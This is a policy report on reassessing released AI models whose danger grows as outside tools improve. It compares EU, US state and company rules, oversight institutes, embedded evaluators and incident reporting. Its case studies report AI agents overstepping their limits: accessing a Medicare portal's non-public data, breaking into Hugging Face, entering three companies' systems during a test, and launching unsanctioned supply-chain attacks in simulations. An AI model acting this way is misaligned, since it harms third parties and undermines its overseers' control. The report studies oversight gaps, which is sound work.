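Commitment 8 requires signatories to divide responsibility for systemic risk among their managers. A company is presumed to comply if it divides responsibility in the following way. A board committee oversees risk management, and senior executives such as the head of research or the head of product are responsible for the risks. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their risk management, and must not also run the research or product business that creates the risk. An internal audit chief or equivalent gives the board independent assurance.

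This separation addresses the conflict of interest. The head of product may lose revenue if an old model gets a higher rating, so someone else should watch for changes. But the Code doesn't specify who decides whether the company has "reasonable grounds to believe" its justification has failed. If the executive who owns the product decides, an independent monitor can warn of a change but can't start a full assessment. A company could avoid this by letting the executive responsible for monitoring order one.

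The frameworks that companies published in 2025 rarely described such arrangements. In a study from the research organisation SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues gave the typical company 0% for having an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors. Some companies may have had suitable staff but not mentioned them. The Code also requires companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without computing power, they cannot retest an old model.

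### Three US state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, which they define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. The laws place heavier duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. None of the three laws clearly requires a developer to reassess a model it has not changed.

| Law | Regular duties | When a model needs a new risk report | Must the developer reassess an unchanged model? |
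|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for signatories of the Code | Framework assessment at least yearly | Before release and when the justification has failed | Yes, if it has reasonable grounds |
| California SB 53 | Yearly framework review; summaries of internal-use assessments, normally every three months | When the developer releases a new or substantially modified model | Only if its own framework promises this |
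| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely modelled on California | Largely modelled on California | Probably only if its own framework promises this |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | As in California, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | When the developer releases a new or substantially modified model | Only if its own framework promises this |

The California law archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) focuses on release. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of one. The developer decides what counts as substantial and only has to explain in its framework how it makes that decision. Better scaffolding from an outside programmer would not modify the model, so it would not trigger this requirement.

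The regular duties do not fill the gap. A large developer must review its general framework for managing risk each year, but it could conclude that its methods are sound without testing any old model. The summaries it sends to the state every three months cover risks from its own use of its models, so they would not normally include misuse by customers.

California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest report from 2026 could therefore become badly wrong by 2028 without the developer having to correct or withdraw it. The exemption will be much harder to use if the developer repeats the old claim after learning that it is wrong.

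The definition of catastrophic risk leaves more room for hazard drift. It excludes harm from a model combined with other software only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, so a developer cannot dismiss a danger simply because somebody else wrote that software. The Legislature also recognised that models behind the frontier might pose significant catastrophic risks in future, and thought that this might call for more legislation. Each year, a state department must consider whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it applies to models at the frontier. That review concerns which models the law covers, but no state official has to check whether a covered model has become more dangerous.

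New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026). Lawmakers replaced much of the original text with wording similar to California's but kept several provisions of their own (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Reassessment therefore probably works much as it does in California. The law also gives a new state office the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). That office might be able to add detail about unchanged models, depending on how far its powers extend.

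The Illinois law passed the state House by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that its definition of catastrophic risk is virtually identical to those in the other two laws. The main difference is its audit requirement. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

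The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work, but has no express duty to test whether a model has become more dangerous. The auditor could still discover that the developer skipped a round of retesting, but only if the developer had promised in its framework to retest old models, for example every six months.

### What companies promise

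In the United States, reassessment of an unchanged model depends largely on each company's own framework. Companies' commitments range from Microsoft's six-month interval to OpenAI's "as needed".

The Code should lead its signatories, which include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, to be more specific about their plans for old models. Each signatory's framework must describe and justify the trigger points for lighter tests, and the signatory must give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The AI Office may therefore know more about these plans than the public does.

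The SaferAI study, published in December 2025, is the most detailed comparison of the public promises. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best existing promise on every criterion.

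| Part of risk management | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **54%** |

Some company had already made each of the promises behind the overall ceiling of 54%, which weakens the argument that better promises are impractical, though a single company might not be able to adopt them all at once. The gap is widest for governance, probably because companies can copy committees and audits from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risks are still being developed.

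Most companies scored close to zero for commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on fixed categories such as biological weapons and hacking. Many used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Some had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. The Code would at least make such weakening easier for the AI Office to spot, because it requires a log of what changed and why with every new version of a framework.

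Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure a model's risk against that of competing models. This method is badly suited to hazard drift, because if a new tool makes every company's models equally better at hacking, no model looks riskier than its rivals even though all of them have become more dangerous. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. OpenAI uses one for biological threats, where it compares its models with the tools of 2021.

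The percentages measure written promises rather than practice, and they have other limits. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that they scored only whether a commitment existed, not how good it was. Their criteria come from a framework that draws on aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their safety practices. Siméon Campos co-wrote both the framework and the study, so SaferAI was partly measuring companies against its own idea of good practice. Different criteria could have produced higher scores.

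A company with a low score may still retest its old models regularly, but customers and regulators cannot rely on retests that it could stop without telling anyone. Written commitments matter more for old models than for new ones, because testers and journalists are drawn to a launch but can easily miss a skipped retest two years later.

Research offers developers limited help in choosing a schedule. Ziosi and colleagues' review of risk management for frontier AI does not say how often to retest an unchanged model, because they left out monitoring and review to keep the project manageable. They also warned that an area with few listed problems may be one that researchers do not yet understand well.

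## Government institutes, outside researchers and incident reports

If a developer does not retest an old model, outsiders may still notice that it has become more dangerous. Government institutes test models, independent researchers look for flaws, and anyone can hear about a serious incident. But most of these outsiders depend on the developer for access, and hardly any of them has a duty to re-examine a model after its release.

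| Channel | What it can see | What it can demand | Must it look again at a released model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers share, often before release | Nothing by law | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Models that developers share, and any open-weight model | Nothing by law | No |
| EU AI Office | Model Reports, incident reports and, if it orders an evaluation, the model itself | Documents, access, restrictions, recalls | No |
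| Researchers with access under the EU Code | The most capable version of a model on the market | Access, if the developer selects them | No |
| Evaluators embedded in a company | What the company agrees to show them | What their agreement provides | Only if their project includes it |
| Public incident databases | Mostly harm that journalists have reported | Nothing | No |

### Institutes in Britain and the United States

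The UK government set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. According to the OECD, AISI evaluates models both before and after release, so its remit allows it to retest an old one. It also has the resources to do so, with £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff by its own account. But no law requires AISI to test any model, and it has no legal power to make a company share one. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes AISI as relying on developers' goodwill.

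That goodwill looked less secure during 2026. In April, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). By September, AISI had said in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to the successor, Mythos 5.1. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* cites a Politico report, based on anonymous sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had tested them.

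In October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he conceded that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" cannot be sure how long its access will last (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

All of these disputes concerned new models. AISI could buy access to an older model that is still on sale, like any other customer, and test it without the developer's cooperation. But it would get the public version, and if that version refused a dangerous request, the testers could not tell whether the model lacked the capability or its safeguards had blocked the answer. For a proper retest, they would still need the developer to switch off the safeguards.

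Deployed models may come closest to being retested when evaluators compare them with newer ones. In September, the AI Security Institute published an evaluation of how often GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other organisations rely on) in simulations, and compared it with previous OpenAI models. The Next Web reported that Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. If testers reran the older model with current tools each time they made such a comparison, they would build up a record of how its score changed, with little extra work. But this evaluation was meant to assess Astra, and nobody is required to keep such a record for Sol.

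The Commerce Department created the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 by renaming and refocusing the US AI Safety Institute. It asked the centre to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified tests of abilities that could threaten national security, such as hacking or making biological weapons. Like AISI, CAISI cannot force a company to hand over a model. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has also held workshops on monitoring AI after release.

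A government institute doesn't need permission to test an open-weight model. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. One of them, R1, had been released eight months earlier, in January. CAISI compared the DeepSeek models with American rivals rather than with their own earlier results, so the tests show which models were more capable or easier to misuse at the time, but not whether R1 had become more dangerous since its release.

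British critics mostly want to give the state more power. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, considered AISI's testing disconnected from regulatory action and called in July for a regulator that could compel access and intervene after harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) describes a clause the government tabled in October that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. A month later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed the lack of statutory access to models as a gap.

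Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises the ten gaps the committee identified. They include the lack of powers to halt unsafe development and the lack of mandatory safety assessments before release. The list does not include the lack of a duty to reassess an unchanged model. A regulator with every power on the list could therefore still leave an old rating in place for years, unless an incident drew its attention.

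### The EU AI Office and its scientific panel

The EU AI Office can force developers to cooperate. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate a model to check whether the developer is complying with the law, if documents have not settled the question, or to investigate systemic risks. It can demand access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office could use its power to investigate systemic risks on an old model that new tools had made more dangerous, but Article 92 does not require it to do so.

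The Office would already have some of the evidence in its files. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires a Model Report to explain how the developer drew out the model's abilities in each relevant test. The report must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from that test, and the Office can ask for more. An official who knew which tools had appeared since the test could tell from these details that the test was out of date, without needing access to the model.

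Somebody at the Office would have to know about those tools, but the chapter's chairs had complained in July 2025 that scanning for such developments was "nobody's job" there. They called the staff exceptional but said there were too few of them and urgent deadlines took up their time. The chairs wanted the Office to set up a foresight unit and to recruit as AISI does, with head-hunters, higher pay and faster hiring. They also asked for a channel through which employees of AI companies could report concerns.

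The Commission opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025. It could reveal that a company had ignored a worrying retest, but only if an employee knows about the problem and reports it. Public information does not show whether the Office has set up a foresight unit or given the job to anyone else, so the chairs' complaint may still hold.

The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who could do some of the scanning. Under Article 90, the panel may send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must state the facts and the reasons for concern, and the Office may then investigate. A general observation that better software is making old models more capable would probably be too vague. An expert who had run one old model with one new tool and obtained a dangerous result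 would have a much stronger case. But the panel has no duty to run such experiments, and the Office has no duty to order an evaluation when it receives an alert.

Findings can also influence developers without a formal investigation. When signatories list the possible risks at the start of a full assessment, they must take into account relevant information from the Office, the panel and any other initiative the Office has endorsed for this purpose. The European Commission gives the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as an example. A signatory could therefore have to consider a finding published by one of the institutes, but only when it next carries out a full assessment.

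### What researchers may test and publish

Measure 3.5 of the Code gives some outside researchers a right that AISI lacks. Signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the version of a model on the market that is most capable with respect to the risk in question. They must also provide the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and the hidden reasoning of both versions where it exists. The version with the fewest safeguards is especially useful for detecting hazard drift because refusals don't interfere with testing.

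This access has several limits. The signatory publishes the selection criteria and chooses the evaluators. The measure applies to each model separately, so it can cover an older model that is still on sale, but it guarantees access only to that model's most capable version. Researchers cannot insist on testing an earlier version that customers still use. The guarantee also doesn't apply to a model that the developer has shown to be about as safe as an accepted reference model, even though that comparison may be out of date.

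Signatories promise not to use legal or technical means to retaliate against these evaluators for testing or publishing. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which cannot delay publication beyond 30 business days after the company learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only when exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk.

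That exception could come up often with hazard drift. A researcher who shows that a free tool makes an old model dangerous also tells attackers which tool to use. There is a good case for delay while the developer adds safeguards, but other developers whose models work with the same tool may meanwhile know nothing about the finding. Measure 3.5 doesn't require anyone to warn them or to send the finding straight to the AI Office. However, once the developer receives a credible finding, it may have the "reasonable grounds to believe" that oblige it to update its Model Report.

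Researchers whom no company has selected are in a weaker position. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system of flaw disclosure modelled on software security, where researchers have reported bugs to companies for decades. Standard report forms would help developers identify the affected version and reproduce the problem. Developers would run broad disclosure programmes and promise not to punish good-faith research. A coordination centre would pass reports to everyone affected, because a flaw in one AI model often appears in others.

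The coordination centre would be the most valuable part of the proposal for catching hazard drift, since a new tool usually works with models from several companies. But a researcher may not think of an improvement as a flaw to report. Someone who writes software that helps an old model plan better will probably announce it as a success. To catch hazard drift, report forms would need to ask about unexpected new abilities as well as failures. Even then, the system would require developers to receive reports without requiring anyone to look for the problem.

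### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could check whether it followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei's pledge in full.

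Outsiders have already had some access to unreleased systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report covers the risk from AI agents that the companies use themselves.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. It also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which introduces four organisations.

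| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine controls on themselves or their successors | Six people for four months; prior approval for the staff they interview |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
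| Goodfire | Models during training, to find and fix unwanted behaviour | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access to OpenAI is "not comparable" to employee-level access. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for non-public information to be redacted. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

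The agreements do contain some useful protections. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, will publish which requests for access the company refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain publicly what limited its work. Readers will at least be able to tell whether evaluators looked for a problem and didn't find it or had no chance to look. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to, but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

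Outside evaluators find independence harder to secure than access. Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Accenture has a commercial interest. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued against such ties in an open letter.

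Employees may also hesitate to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them said publicly that they believed it was over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whatever the reason, staff who fear for their jobs are less likely to mention that a retest of an old model went badly.

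The four projects at OpenAI concentrate on training, internal use and the quality of current tests. None aims to find out whether an older model has become more dangerous. These priorities are reasonable for a few people with a few weeks, since the newest models are the most capable. The pledge at Anthropic has more potential, because evaluators who check whether a company is keeping its commitments could also check a promise to retest old models every six months, provided the company has made one.

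An investigation at OpenAI over the summer suggests that outside researchers might miss a lot if they don't have time to read the records they are given. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, had six days on site to study how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

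### What an incident reveals, and when

Unlike a test, an incident report starts with harm. Suppose a programmer releases a tool in March that lets a two-year-old model carry out attacks it used to fail at. A criminal uses the model in June, the victim discovers the attack in August, and investigators identify the model in October. If the developer reports the incident the same day, it meets every deadline in the table below, but the warning comes seven months after the model became more dangerous.

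Each of these steps can also fail. The victim may never notice, and investigators may not realise that the attacker used AI, let alone identify the model and version. These failures hardly matter for frequent, minor harms, because enough cases will surface for someone to spot a pattern. But with a risk such as a biological weapon, the first incident could be the disaster that the rating was supposed to prevent.

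| Rule | What the developer must report | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
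| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours |

The two sets of rules differ more in what they count as an incident than in their deadlines. California's "critical safety incident" covers four situations: death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights; death or injury from a loss of control over a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; and a model deceiving its own developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An ordinary data breach that injures nobody would usually fit none of these, whereas a serious one would count under the Code. Neither set of rules requires an incident report simply because a model has become more capable.

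Like WHO's 24-hour rule for new influenza infections, these deadlines start late. Under the Code, the deadline runs from when the developer knows or strongly suspects that its model was involved in an incident. A company that isn't looking can stay unaware for a long time. To address this, Measure 9.1 requires signatories to review outside sources such as police reports, news, social media, research papers and incident databases, though this review looks only for harm that has already happened.

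The Code makes less use of near misses, which could give an earlier warning because nobody has yet been harmed. A near miss can be grounds for updating a Model Report, but signatories have to include near misses in an incident report only when they are part of a pattern connected to a serious incident. The Commons committee recommended that the UK make reporting of both incidents and near misses mandatory.

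After the first report, the Code requires a signatory to send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must analyse the root cause, including what the model was asked and which safeguards failed. If the cause were a new outside tool, the AI Office would learn about it from these reports, and the developer would have a reason to reassess the model.

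### The Medicare portal

Two cases from 2026 show how long it can take to notice and disclose an incident. In both, an AI agent misbehaved during a developer's evaluation. Nobody has suggested that an old model had become more dangerous since its release, so the cases are not examples of hazard drift.

In June, an OpenAI agent on an internal research task accessed non-public data in a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. The dates below are in Australian time and come mainly from government emails and messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

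| Date | Who learned or acted | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent gains access; nobody notices | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | Up to 54 days |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, which runs Medicare | At least 29 days |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email | About 36 hours |
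| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 4 days |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 4 days |
| Late September | The prime minister tells the public | A few days |

OpenAI noticed the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to search old records of its agents' activity. Almost eight weeks passed before that search found the breach. This was the longest part of the delay, and no reporting deadline would have shortened it. The next four weeks are harder to excuse. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a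 parliamentary hearing on 6 October and accepted that it is better to inform people early, even with partial information.

The affected organisation had not noticed the breach. Kwon agreed at the hearing that it "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Australia's AI Safety Institute, the public body with the most relevant expertise, was among the last to know. An official at Services Australia explained that the agency had concentrated on verifying and fixing the problem first. That was sensible for security, but the institute could not assess the incident until someone told it.

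Existing rules might not have helped much. If the Code's five-day deadline had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August, more than three weeks before it sent the email. But that report would have gone to authorities in Europe, and OpenAI could have argued that the breach was not serious, since Services Australia rated the impact as low. The incident would probably not have counted under California's definition, because nobody was hurt. Australia is now considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

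Detection improved afterwards. OpenAI began to monitor training in real time, and it reported a later breach in New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI said its search through old records cost more than $500,000 a day. By October it had informed over 100 organisations of incidents. Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar cases involving Australian government websites. Companies can evidently search their past records on a large scale when they have a reason to, but here they were looking for misbehaviour, not for signs that a released model had gained new abilities.

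### The Gemini tests

In May, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a security test that an outside firm, Irregular, was running.

| Date | Who learned or acted |
|---|---|
| May | Gemini enters three companies' systems during the test |
| Late July | Irregular notifies the AI developers affected |
| 18 September | *The Wall Street Journal* reports the breaches; Google and Irregular confirm them |

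Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that Google said it made sure the three companies knew. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* adds that Google notified authorities. Neither article says when Google told them, so we don't know how long the companies went uninformed, which is the delay that mattered most to them. The public waited about four months and learned of the breaches from a newspaper.

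Google argued that it didn't need to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The model had stopped by itself in all three cases. That is a fair reason to consider the incident less serious, but a weak reason not to disclose it, because other developers could have learned from it how easily a test can reach real systems. By September, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed breaches from the same series of tests.

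The case also shows that retesting is itself risky. AISI, too, has published a report on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of its routine cyber evaluations, and on 1 October it described how it had made its testing environment more secure. Retesting old models more often, with better tools and fewer safeguards, means accepting that some tests will go wrong and paying for stronger isolation.

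### Why a count of incidents can mislead

Public databases make incidents easier to find. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone. Editors review the submissions and group reports of the same event. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to collect news articles and to select and classify the relevant ones. Both depend heavily on journalists, so they miss incidents that victims and companies keep to themselves, and they cover some countries and languages better than others.

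It is tempting to read a rising count as evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous. But the number of incidents in a database, N, depends on three things:

N = U × h × r

The number of incidents in the database is U × h × r, where U is how much people use AI, h is the number of incidents per unit of use, and r is the share of incidents that reach the database. Only a rise in h would suggest that use has become more dangerous. If use doubles and the reported share rises from 10% to 15%, the count triples even though h has not changed. A real increase in h can also go unnoticed, because the count stays the same if h doubles, the reported share halves and use is constant.

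Both U and r probably rose in 2026. More people were using AI agents, and the Hugging Face attack led companies to search their records and journalists to ask questions. The Medicare breach happened in June and the Gemini breach in May, but both became public in September. Counting incidents by the date of the first news report would therefore show a jump in September, partly because people were looking harder.

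Even a correct estimate of h for all AI would not reveal hazard drift, because new models keep replacing old ones. An analyst would need monthly figures for incidents and usage of a single unchanged model. News reports often leave out the model's version. Developers have usage figures for the models they host, but none of the incident rules above requires them to publish them. Nobody has complete usage figures for an open-weight model that people run on their own computers.

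A single well-documented incident can be more informative than the total. If a criminal used a two-year-old model to do something it had failed to do in its release tests, that one case would justify a retest. The database entry would have to identify the model and the software around it, and someone at the developer would have to compare the incident with the old test results. The Code requires signatories at least to read such databases. Elsewhere, whether anyone makes the comparison depends on the company's own promises or on an interested outsider.

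## Retired, superseded and openly released models

Nobody has a general duty to reassess an AI model once its developer has moved on to a better one. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to creating such a duty. Signatories must monitor an old model while it is on the market, and update its Model Report if they have reason to believe its risks are no longer acceptable. The duty to monitor ends when the developer retires the model. In the United States, an unchanged model usually needs a new assessment only if its developer has promised one.

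A developer can move on from a model in four ways, and they differ in who can still do something about it.

| State of the model | Who can test it | Who can restrict it | What the Code requires of signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superseded but still sold | The developer, and any customer with the safeguards on | The developer or the EU AI Office | Monitoring, and a new report if there are grounds for one |
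| Withdrawn from one product, kept in another | The developer, and customers of the remaining product | The developer or the EU AI Office | The same, until the last product closes |
| Withdrawn, weights preserved | The developer and anyone it lets in | The developer | Security for the weights, with an exemption for weaker models |
| Open-weight | Anyone with suitable hardware | Nobody, once people have copies | Monitoring while the developer offers it, but no security for the weights |

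### Years on sale after a better model arrives

A superseded model can stay on sale for a long time. OpenAI's shutdown page, *Deprecations*, listed 23 October 2026 as the last day for a June 2023 version of GPT-4, 40 months later. GPT-5, from August 2025, was due to go on 11 December 2026, after 16 months.

OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before removing a generally available model, and sometimes only two weeks for a preview. It reserves the right to shorten these periods for safety or compliance reasons, so it could act quickly if a retest showed that a model had become more dangerous. However, the page that sets out these notice periods does not commit OpenAI to retesting.

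OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning, which is one way its old models could become more dangerous. Existing customers will not be able to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027, but they can still connect an old model to new scaffolding. OpenAI also planned to shut down its Evals platform, where customers stored and ran their own tests, on 30 November 2026, so anyone who wanted to repeat an old test after that date had to move it elsewhere first.

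*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early policy proposal, suggested that developers repeat a light risk assessment of every deployed model at regular intervals, for example every three months. Developers would take account of new techniques for improving models after release, which they would track by watching what customers build and what researchers publish. At three-month intervals, the 2023 version of GPT-4 would have gone through 13 light assessments before its shutdown.

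Few companies have made such a definite promise. In one of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, the company sets no interval for retesting and says only that it "may choose to reevaluate certain models" after it revises the framework. This wording does not require the company to retest a model when the outside world changes.

### The six-monthly update

The Code does set a fixed interval for some models. Under Measure 7.6, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, a signatory must send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for any model "amongst their respective most capable models available on the market". It doesn't have to do so if any of these conditions holds:

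- The model's capabilities, propensities (its tendencies in behaviour) and affordances (such as the tools and computing power it can use) have not changed since the last report.
- The signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- For every systemic risk, the model counts as at least as safe as an accepted reference model.

Suppose a developer releases a model in January and a clearly better one in May. The January model's first six-monthly update would be due in July, but by then it is no longer among the developer's most capable models, so the update may never happen. A company that replaces its best model every five months could avoid these updates altogether without breaking any rule. OpenAI has released models even closer together than that. It began selling GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and launched its first GPT-6.2 models in November.

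For a model that is still among the best, the exception for unchanged models matters most. Suppose an outside programmer releases software that helps the model plan longer cyberattacks. The text of the Code counts against a developer's claim that it owes no update because it has not touched the model. The measure containing the exception treats new tools and extra computing power as possible changes, and doesn't say that the developer must supply them. The exception also applies only if nothing has changed, which a developer will struggle to show if it has not retested its model.

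Even on this strict reading, a developer could plausibly skip the update after other outside changes. Elsewhere, the Code lists the number and skill of potential attackers, and the vulnerability of their potential targets, as sources of systemic risk. If more criminals learn to use a model, or if hospitals' computer systems become easier to break into, the danger rises even though the model's capabilities have not changed.

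The event-based duty to update a Model Report closes much of this gap, because it also covers superseded models and applies whenever the old assessment turns out to be materially inaccurate. But it depends on somebody noticing the inaccuracy. A fixed date requires a developer to check even when nothing seems wrong, and the Code sets no such date for superseded models.

### Models that may never get a report

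Some old models have no Model Report to update. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new releases since 2 August 2025, as the Future of Life Institute explains, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before then comply.

Several important models will be retired by then. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models the rules were meant to cover. OpenAI scheduled o3 to shut down on 11 December 2026. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), a calendar for programmers, reported that Google would start sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to newer models on 1 December. Both dates fall about eight months before the deadline, so neither model may ever need a full assessment under the Code.

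The extra two years are understandable, since assessing a model takes a lot of work once the staff who built it have moved on. GPT-5 just missed the extension because its first version is dated 7 August 2025.

### GPT-5.5, retired and still on sale

A model can be retired for most people and still be on the market. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reported that subscribers would lose GPT-5.5 in all three products on 14 October 2026. Developers could keep using it through the API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model.

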